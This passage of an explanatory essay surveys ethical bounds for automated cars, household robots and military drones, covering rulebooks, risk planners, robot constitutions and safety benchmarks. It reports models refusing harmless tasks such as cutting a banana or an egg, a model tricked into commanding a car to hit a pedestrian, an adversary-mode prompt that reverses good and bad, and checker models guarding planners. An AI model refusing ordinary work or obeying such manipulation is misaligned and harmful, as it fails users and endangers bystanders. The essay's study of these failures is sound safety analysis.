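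There is a good case for the second ordering, since the driver in the opposite lane did nothing wrong. But it spares that driver by making the crash worse for the car's own passengers, who are also blameless. A company that ranks fault first may also be protecting itself from lawsuits, and readers can't tell from the rulebook which reason it had.

Censi and colleagues said nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They ranked human safety first and considered almost every other priority open to discussion.

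### Deciding when a risk is low enough

A strict ranking can produce silly behaviour. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 15 km/h on a 3 km stretch of road where passing means crossing the centre line by 10 cm. If staying in lane ranks above making progress, an automated car will follow the cyclist for 12 minutes, even with an empty road ahead, because no amount of saved time can outweigh crossing the line.

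Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way out. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, gives each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The rule's score becomes

max(ρ − γ, 0)

Every plan at or below the threshold scores zero, so lower-ranked rules decide between them. A lane-keeping threshold of 10 cm would let the car pass the cyclist.

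In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The chance that one of them steps into the road is small, but it rises if the car slows down, because people may think the car is giving way. The collision rule's score is the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
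| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Keep going, but move over 1 m | 0 | – | 0 |

The collision rule ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. If the designer tolerates a collision probability of 0.001, the car should keep going, because this plan breaks no other rule. If the limit is stricter, the car should move over if a one-metre deviation is acceptable, and otherwise brake hard. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, but it is the best plan if the designer considers only the worst case, tolerates a score of 175 but not 225, and doesn't allow the one-metre deviation.

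Each of the four plans is therefore best under some setting, although the order of the rules never changes. A regulator who approved the order without seeing the thresholds would know very little about how the car treats pedestrians. At the tolerated rate of 0.001, a car that passed ten such groups a day would hit somebody about every hundred days.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that goes through the rules in order of priority and discards the plans that can't be best. If it runs out of time, it returns a plan with a proven limit on how far that plan falls short of the best one. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated highway merge.

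A car may have only a tenth of a second to choose a plan, which makes ranked rules hard to apply. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Solving the tiers one after another would take too long, so the controller solves them together and gives each tier a much larger penalty weight than the one below. The researchers, most of whom work at Daimler Truck's subsidiary TORC Robotics, acknowledge that these penalties only imitate a ranking, because they are terms in the objective function.

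The controller squares each violation before weighting it, so small violations receive very small penalties. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1. A safety violation of 0.05 receives a penalty of 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, while a comfort violation of 2 receives a penalty of 1 × 2² = 4. The controller would allow the small loss of safety for a smoother ride. Only the physical limits on steering, speed and acceleration are hard constraints.

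In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller broke safety and regulatory rules about as often, on average, as the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. Its median solving time was 28 ms. The controller ranks distance to other vehicles in the bottom tier, below passenger comfort, although a separate rule against collisions is in the top tier. Following closely puts some of the risk on the people in front, and I would expect them to object to ranking their distance from the car behind below a smooth ride for its passengers.

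The right order of rules can also depend on the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests built on rulebooks, treats its rankings only as a baseline. For an ambulance on an emergency call, progress may rank above the rules of the road, so the ambulance may drive against traffic.

### Putting a number on each person's risk

Rankings still don't say how to divide the 2.6 m between the cyclist and the lorry when every position in the permitted range satisfies the rules. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, address this directly. Their planner, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, calculates a risk for every road user under every plan:

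R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and p reflects the uncertainty in those predictions. The team measures H by the chance of serious injury, using a curve fitted to US crash reports. The curve does not include age or gender as factors.

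Harm depends largely on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m_A and m_B, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (their relative speed)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s, or 94% and 6% of the total change. The same probability of collision therefore means a much greater risk for the cyclist than for the people in the car.

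The planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risks, and picks the path with the lowest cost. Comfort and travel time contribute to the cost, and so do four principles for distributing risk:

- **Least total risk.** J_B is the average of everyone's risks.
- **Equal treatment.** J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores how likely that harm is.
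- **Responsibility.** J_R reduces the weight of a person's risk by a fraction r if that person helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

A fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, applies before the planner compares costs. The planner may choose a path that exceeds the maximum only if it has no other option, and in that case it ignores comfort and travel time. The maximum is therefore a hard constraint with an exception for emergencies, much like Gerdes and Thornton's soft constraints.

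Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1 so that a careless pedestrian's risk always carries some weight. As printed, however, J_B divides by the number of people but J_R does not. With two people and r = 0.6, the careless pedestrian's risk R would contribute 0.5R − 0.6R = −0.1R to these two terms, so increasing it would improve the planner's score. Dividing J_R by the number of people as well would fix this.

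### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car has two plans for overtaking. Plan A keeps well away from the lorry, and plan B gives the cyclist more room. This example uses far higher risks than those on a real road so that the arithmetic is easier to read.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 | 0.05 | |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| Total risk | 0.08 | 0.09 | A |
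| Highest individual risk | 0.06 | 0.05 | B |
| Difference between the two | 0.04 | 0.01 | B |
| Within a cap of 0.055 per person | No | Yes | B |

The planner would choose plan A to minimise total risk, but plan B to protect the worst-off or equalise risk. The risk cap rules out plan A whatever its other merits. A cap below 0.05 would rule out both plans, and the planner would then fall back on its risk costs.

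Without a cap, the choice between the plans depends on the weights. If only the total-risk and equality terms are counted, with weights w_B and w_E, plan A scores 0.04w_B + 0.04w_E and plan B scores 0.045w_B + 0.01w_E, where lower is better. With both weights set to 1, plan B is better, scoring 0.055 against plan A's 0.08. Plan A is better only if total risk has more than six times the weight of equality.

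Equality also has a drawback. A third plan that put a risk of 0.07 on each person would be perfectly equal but worse for both of them than either A or B. If equality had more than 2.5 times the weight of total risk, this plan would score better than B on these two terms combined. The cap prevents this choice as long as at least one plan falls within it.

The table identifies the worst-off person by risk, while Geisslinger and colleagues' formula uses harm alone, which can reverse the ranking of the plans. Suppose plan B passes the cyclist at a higher speed to spend less time in the lorry's lane. The cyclist's risk of 0.06 under A might be a 10% chance of harm 0.6, and the risk of 0.04 under B a 5% chance of harm 0.8. If the passenger would suffer less than 0.6 under either plan, the formula ranks A above B, because the worst possible harm is 0.6 under A and 0.8 under B. Anyone who wants to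 program or criticise a rule to protect the worst-off therefore first needs a definition of "worst-off".

### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and the team designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weights, but the team left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

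Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's occupants faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other people faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, because a crash hurts them more.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support, since total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The results show that the planner reduces the quantity it was built to reduce, but they are weak evidence that fewer cyclists would be hospitalized.

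### If the harm estimates are wrong

Gerdes and Thornton had already doubted that a car could estimate harm well. Its sensors may misclassify an object or miss a person's posture. Better information could even make matters worse. In an example they cite from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car chooses to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. Riders would then have a reason not to wear helmets.

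Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no model will be perfect and that this is no reason to leave ethics out of the software. They also avoid the helmet problem by using only broad factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact. That reply is reasonable, but whether an error matters depends on how close the decision is. In the cyclist example, let k be the cyclist's true harm divided by the estimate. Plan A has the lower total risk only if

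0.02 + 0.06k < 0.05 + 0.04k

which means k < 1.5. If the crash would hurt the cyclist more than one and a half times as badly as the model predicts, B is better on total risk as well. A designer could run this check on every close decision and have the car hang back when a plausible error would change the answer.

Risk also depends on who is estimating it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that a car may have its exact path planned while a driver with that car in their blind spot cannot tell where it is going. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for calculating risk only from the car's side. Their own planner can minimise the risk calculated from the car's side, from everyone else's, or the average of the two.

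They ran it on 683 simulated scenes. Compared with the selfish setting, the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. The planner merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. However, the team set those drivers' uncertainty by hand, and a real car would have to estimate it.

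### What the weights conceal

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that Geisslinger's planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example supports the second objection. Adding the principles together doesn't resolve the conflict, because the weights determine which principle prevails, and equal weights are also a choice.

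Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights and the maximum risk, and don't claim to have found the right values themselves. They argue that explicit numbers make a public debate possible. They have the better argument here, since a planner with no ethical terms also distributes risk, but nobody can see how. However, they also want to let users choose the settings. A passenger who lowers the weight on equality saves a few seconds or gains some safety, while the cyclist, who has no access to the settings, bears more risk. The passenger doesn't own the road, so this choice differs from the old man's decision about who could enter his own bedroom.

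Rulebooks are easier to read than weights, but their thresholds and violation scores can hide the same choices. For this kind of planner, a cap on individual risk seems the most useful number to publish. A cyclist can understand a promise that no overtaking car will knowingly expose them to more than a certain risk if it has an alternative, and a tester can check for breaches.

### Rare crashes and everyday overtaking

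Another objection is that cars almost never have to choose whom to hit, so studying such choices is wasted effort. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues agree in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* that research has concentrated on these dilemmas and neglected ordinary decisions such as overtaking cyclists. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) likewise argues that cars need to do more than react in rare emergencies.

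This objection is strong against a car with a special program for dilemmas but weak against risk planners, which apply the same calculation to every overtaking manoeuvre. Someone still has to decide what the car should do in the rare case, because the software will do something when it arises. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book by Paulo and Kirchmair and quotes their view that the public has to make that decision.

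### A test car that brakes or steers

Much of the recent work has been tested only in simulation, but *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of risk-based decisions on a real vehicle. The team, which included engineers from Bosch and the Dutch research organisation TNO, fitted a car with radar, cameras and software that reacts when a pedestrian appears late, for instance from behind a parked vehicle. They designed the car for four common types of accident, which accounted for 75.4% of the 1,541 killed or seriously injured pedestrians in a study of German crash data.

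In normal driving, the software steers while a person controls the accelerator and brake. When the software predicts a collision, it generates a set of emergency braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each, and carries out the least risky one. In the tests, steering could avoid some collisions that braking alone could not. Where a collision was unavoidable, steering could turn a frontal impact into a side impact.

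This car minimises risk but has no term for sharing it fairly. The team followed a regulation that keeps emergency steering within the lane, and this hard constraint affects who bears the risk. The car can't swerve into oncoming traffic to save a pedestrian, even if the calculation would favour it. The risk estimate covers only collisions with the pedestrian, so the danger that hard braking creates for a driver close behind does not affect the choice.

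## General-purpose robots governed by written constitutions

Unlike an automated car, which is built to drive, a general-purpose robot has no fixed job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes an AI model that controls many kinds of robot and can do tasks it was never trained on. Nobody can write rules for each task such a robot might do, as the ALMI team did for falls and mealtimes.

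Conventional limits don't prevent every kind of harm. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner can find a collision-free path for a robot arm and still use it to put a phone in water. This ruins the phone even though the arm stays within its force limits.

The models that cause this problem also offer a new way to set bounds, because they can process written language. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws partly because nobody could program a robot in English. Now a designer can write a set of rules in English, called a robot constitution, and put it at the start of every request to the model that directs the robot.

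### Rules from imagined accidents

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted rules drawn from everyday situations. Staging real accidents would be dangerous, so they had AI models invent them. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model that can interpret images suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the picture to show it.

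The first model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw makes sense for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. The model also wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The team built more scenes from injury reports collected by about 100 US hospitals. In one, a man slices carrots without the slicer's guard. The team used these scenes for test questions but drew the rules in its robot constitutions only from the pictures.

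A merging program then went through the long list of rules and kept a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict with the rules already there. One of the resulting constitutions, 64 lines long, includes rules to respect people's privacy and to obtain consent before any action. These rules are ethical bounds that nobody had to think of for a particular task.

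The merging program can still leave conflicts. The same constitution tells the robot not to hesitate to seek help when a situation becomes unsafe, but if the old man is unconscious on the floor, the robot can't obtain his consent to call anyone. ALMI's rules had the same fault. Here the first rule puts human safety above everything else, which probably means the robot should call, but the model has to work that out during the emergency. The checkers that found ALMI's conflicts don't work here because they need rules in a formal language.

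Some generated rules are odd, such as one that forbade the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues note that a hospital might want this rule, although it would make most robots nearly useless.

### An exception to the First Law

To improve a rule, the team asks a language model for a situation where following it gives the wrong result. The model then amends the rule to cover that situation, and the process repeats.

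Asimov's First Law, which the Bristol teams used as a test code, forbids a robot to injure a human being. A surgical robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because the incision would injure the patient. In Sermanet and colleagues' example, the amendment adds an "unless" clause based on minimising harm, which allows the robot to operate.

This clause resembles a defeater in a SLEEC rule, but it is much harder to check. "Unless a smoke alarm sounds" depends on one reading, whereas to apply "unless this minimises harm", the robot has to predict and compare the results of operating and not operating. The amendment changes the First Law from a hard constraint into something more like a penalty term, because a large enough benefit can now justify an injury. Without a separate rule about consent, it would also justify operating on a patient who had refused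 surgery.

### The agreement scores

The team tested 339 constitutions on its ASIMOV benchmark, which is unrelated to the US military programme of the same name. For each scene, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model judged whether an instruction violated the constitution, and the team compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. Without a constitution, the model judged directly whether the instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues admit that this question is vaguer and puts the model at a disadvantage.

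Every test ran in two modes. In adversary mode, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution strictly. This mode imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
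| The same after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 merged rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same after five amendments | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 merged rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last row shows the best average result. Amendments raised the 32-rule constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, and about two-thirds of that rise came from adversary mode. Before amendment, this constitution did worse in normal mode than no constitution. Amending Asimov's laws ten times lowered their score in both modes, so the process can also make rules worse.

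Constitutions help most when the model is corrupted. In normal mode, the top-scoring constitution beat having none by only 4.1 points, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Sermanet and colleagues explain the difference using the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area. A model whose sense of good and bad is reversed can still identify which side of the fence the robot is on. This rule looks like a conventional bound. A rule to respect people's privacy is more vulnerable to this attack because applying it requires the kind of judgement that the attacker has reversed.

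The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, and the model has to process all of it for each request. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review any constitution before using it, but few people will properly check one this long. A constitution based on science-fiction plots averaged 82.3% with about 12,500 characters. Losing two points seems worthwhile for a constitution that people can read.

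### Why 84.3% is not a bound

People labelled only 1,140 of the benchmark's roughly 2.9 million instructions, and 789 of those labels concern the edited pictures. If every label counted equally, chance could shift a score near 88% by about two points either way. The best constitution was also chosen from 339 candidates by its score, and picking the top scorer from so many tends to overstate how good it is.

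More labels would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't be a bound. The 84.3% averages a normal model with a deliberately corrupted one, so it isn't the success rate of any robot in use. The benchmark also counts all mistakes equally, so wrongly refusing to cut a banana lowers the score as much as wrongly agreeing to cut a hand. In live tests over video calls, the model approved using a knife on a banana and refused to use it on a hand, but on another occasion it refused to cut a banana because it considered the fruit fragile.

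A score of 84.3% does not establish a bound, which rules out a particular outcome every time, because a model with that score could still approve every instruction in some rare, lethal category. The benchmark also tests only judgements about instructions, and no robot carried out the instructions.

Sermanet and colleagues claim no guarantee. They offer their constitutions for research only and don't recommend a universal one, because the right rules depend on local law, culture and the workplace. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while a hospital needs robots that can work beside people. People can also disagree about the right answer to a single question. In another live test, the model refused to cut an egg because it classed it as a living thing, and some people would agree.

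### A second model to check the first

A constitution inside the planner gives limited protection, because an attacker who manipulates the planner can make it ignore the constitution too. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a "safety brain", a separate, guarded module between the planner and the robot's body. Before any instruction reached the body or any reply reached the user, this module would check it for violations of the module's own constitution, using trusted camera images.

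They tested the system's main check on seven driving scenes from an earlier study, but did not build the whole system. In the earlier study, attackers had tricked a model into issuing commands such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. A second model with no constitution caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when its prompt told it to reason first and to ignore any claim that the scene was unreal. With one 24-rule constitution, amended twice, it also caught all seven without those instructions. This is weak evidence because every command was harmful, so a checker that refused everything would also have caught all seven.

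The safety brain has the same place in the robot as the enforcer on de Niza and colleagues' drone. The enforcer was a small program that engineers could verify, but the safety brain would be another large AI model applying rules in English. It would offer a second chance to catch a mistake, but no proof that the mistake would be caught. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

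Zhu and colleagues have since built something close to this design. They first measured how much harm robots do without it. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, controlled a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The tasks included carrying a drink past a laptop and lowering a dumbbell into a laundry basket just after a cat had jumped in. The harm rate is

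HR = harmful runs / all runs

A run counts as harmful if the robot causes harm or creates a clear danger of it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. The rates of harmful runs ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest figure equals 10 out of 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks.

Their system, also called LEASH, adds three checks, or gates. The first examines the user's request, the second examines each action the planner proposes, and the third examines steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. The planner and the gates share one written safety policy. At each gate, a separate model looks at the current camera images and gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. The robot may proceed only if

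s > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen for that gate. This is a hard constraint, but it constrains an estimate of safety, and the robot will still do something dangerous if the estimate is wrong.

The gates also have to be fast. When the team tried a general-purpose model as the checker, each check took about 20 seconds and each task needed at least ten checks, so they switched to models that only score or choose between fixed answers. With the gates in place, harm fell for all six planners, and four caused none in the physical tasks. That is a large improvement, although 13 tasks are too few to establish that a harm rate is zero. Some planners also became so cautious around real people that they struggled to work with them, which had not happened in similar simulated scenes.

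The checks have to sit above the models that turn plans into movements, because those models may not recognise danger at all. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a safety dataset, tests them on scenes where the robot should stay still, such as one with a person's hand in the way. It reports that four such models acted unsafely in every test, and that safety training cut another model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. The test counts almost any movement as unsafe, even backing away, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly, and these rates probably overstate the danger.

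### Weight limits written in English

A constitution can also contain ordinary performance bounds. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep to them, using a new version of the benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. Under the instructions in one example, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model sees a picture and has to point to the objects the robot can lift within those limits. The answer counts as a violation if any point lands on an object that breaks them.

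The test used 164 pairs of pictures and constraints, and at least 80% of the human raters had to agree that a picture contained a forbidden object. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints in a reported 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these three.

A robot with a load sensor and a fixed cut-off would refuse to lift a 25 kg box whenever the sensor worked. A model that reads the limit as a sentence has to recognise the box, estimate its weight from an image and apply the rule. Writing a performance bound in English can therefore make it weaker. This matters less for an ethical bound such as "respect his privacy", because there is no sensor for privacy.

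The same models did well when they only had to recognise danger in a written scene. The three large models picked the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, and the best score was 74%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did much worse on videos than on text. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots because they often need small models that can respond quickly.

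Letting a model reason for longer improved its safety, and so did training it on examples of reasoning about a robot's limits. Jindal and colleagues' specially trained models beat all the general ones on these tests. But longer reasoning takes time, and a robot that acts too late cannot prevent an injury. In the video test, models had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average.

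ASIMOV-2.0 is harder than the first version but covers less ethics. Its three parts test injuries described in text, injuries shown in video and physical constraints. It has no equivalent of the first version's ethical dilemmas, and a robot could pass it even if it ignored the old man's closed bedroom door.

### The tests for Gemini Robotics 2

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released three new robot models. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a planner that talks to people, breaks a job into steps and passes each step to a second model that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark with it, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER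 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the planner must also enforce safety constraints and monitor its surroundings while another model moves the robot.

Asking for help is an important addition because the model had to answer in the earlier tests, while a robot that is unsure whether a fallen man wants an ambulance can ask him. Google's launch posts give no scores for this benchmark and refer readers to a separate technical report.

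The company did publish a chart of two other safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, gives these figures from it:

| Test | ER 1.6 (April 2026) | ER 2 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within a metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

ER 2's predecessor was built for robots but did worse on both tests than the two general-purpose models. The improvement in a few months is so large that the poor results of 2025 are a bad guide to current models. Still, a planner that is right about people nearby 93% of the time falls short of the standard for the factory arm, which must keep its separation distance on every approach.

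A planner may also score differently once it is part of a working robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra's reported success on one set of 42 tasks ranges from 22% to 85%, depending on the surrounding software and the test procedure. Many tests also pause the environment while the model computes, but people in a real kitchen keep moving. The survey recommends reporting separate results for abilities such as memory, reasoning and safety, because a single total could hide a dangerous weakness.

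### What still depends on conventional safety systems

Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as a complete safety system. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes explicit reasoning about safety violations as part of a mechanism with several layers. For the version that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends three:

- A reasoning model such as ER 2 judges whether an action makes sense in the scene.
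- Low-level controllers plan collision-free motion and manage balance and force.
- Safety mechanisms specific to the hardware provide a further layer of protection.

Conventional software and hardware therefore still enforce the distance and force bounds from the factory example. The constitution or safety policy covers what those systems can't detect, such as whether the gripper is holding a phone over a bowl of water.

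Stopping for people falls partly in both layers. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada calls this a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in the earlier 1.5 models but warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

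Speed is one reason to keep a conventional stop as well. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one camera image per second. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.6 m between images, more than twice the 0.77 m that the factory arm needs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also forbids safety-critical uses of the planner, including in healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This appears to rule out the rehabilitation robot, and probably a home robot that an old man relies on to call for help after a fall.

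One of the clearest ethical bounds in these documents applies to the people responsible for the robot. Utomo reports that Google requires developers to inform identifiable people and get their consent before letting them near the robot, because it records video and audio. This would protect the old man's visitors as well as the man himself, but it relies on whoever runs the robot. If a neighbour drops in unannounced, somebody has to remember to ask her before the camera sees her.

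## A drone benchmark that scores ethical readiness

In 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called ASIMOV, which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. The programme tries to score how a whole machine behaves, with separate scores for its ethics and its technical skill. With DARPA funding, one team built a benchmark called REBAR and used it on a simulated drone.

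### Arkin's ethical governor

Well before this programme, around 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for military robots. This module checks a robot's proposed use of force against the laws of war and the rules of its mission. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner write in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that in their robot "the performance bounds are ethical ones".

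The governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It first checks the prohibitions, which are hard constraints, and blocks the use of force if any applies. It also blocks force that the mission's rules don't require. If the proposed force passes both checks, the governor weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military purpose, so harm that no prohibition covers works more like a penalty term.

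In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. Its controller proposed an attack whenever it identified an enemy, but the governor blocked this one because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported the reason to the commander. The rule protected the place, so the governor would have needed a different rule to stop an attack on the same funeral in an open field.

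The design also kept a running total called guilt, an older relative of the "mechanical guilt" proposed in 2026. After using force, the robot estimated the harm it had done and added to the total:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the outcome was, and θ is a threshold set before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions. If β − θ is 40, the robot adds 30 points when a is 0.75 but only 10 when a is 0.25, so the same deaths count for a third as much on the more important mission. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons in stages, unless an operator overrides the restriction. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked.

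*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the governor must classify a situation correctly before it can apply any rule. Arkin and colleagues admit that they assumed accurate recognition, which was beyond the technology of the time in most situations, but they expected robots to become better at it than people eventually. A robot that recognised everyone correctly might still do the wrong thing, so a test has to examine recognition and choice of action separately.

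### A programme to measure ethics

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for benchmarks that evaluate a system's ethical decisions separately from its technical performance. It was more interested in how a system reasons than in how well it detects objects. Contractors would build the tests, but not weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considered them the most demanding.

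The benchmarks start from five principles the US Defense Department adopted for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA suggested expressing the results as readiness levels, modeled on the Technology Readiness Levels of the 1970s, which rate how close an invention is to practical use.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves over two 12-month phases:

| Quality of the benchmark | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
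|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of cases it can score | 800 of 1,000 cases, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: stability under small changes | 30 of 50 similar cases get the same score, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness: how far its inputs can be cut | From 100 inputs to 40, or 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

The repeatability target is unclear because the call defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but its example counts how often the benchmark returns the same level. By the example's method, a benchmark that gave every scene a 5 would score 100%. Counting correct levels would expose this flaw, but someone would first have to decide what the correct levels are. Some small changes to a scene should also change the result, since adding one child barely alters the picture but may completely change what the drone should do.

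This programme also uses "ethical" in a particular sense. DARPA's programme web page, *ASIMOV*, defines military operational values as the principles and standards that guide military personnel, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. Carrying out the mission therefore counts towards the ethical result. This makes ethical performance harder to separate from technical performance, although a soldier may well have a duty to carry out lawful orders.

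In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including Kitware, Saab and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said DARPA did not know whether the goal was "even possible" but thought the stakes were too high not to try.

The policy behind the benchmarks has been changing since then. DARPA's call refers contractors to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's guidelines for autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 department memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reported that the department was rewriting its policy on AI-powered weapons. A benchmark that follows the department's policy could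 give an unchanged drone a better score after a revision.

### From five principles to 135 measurements

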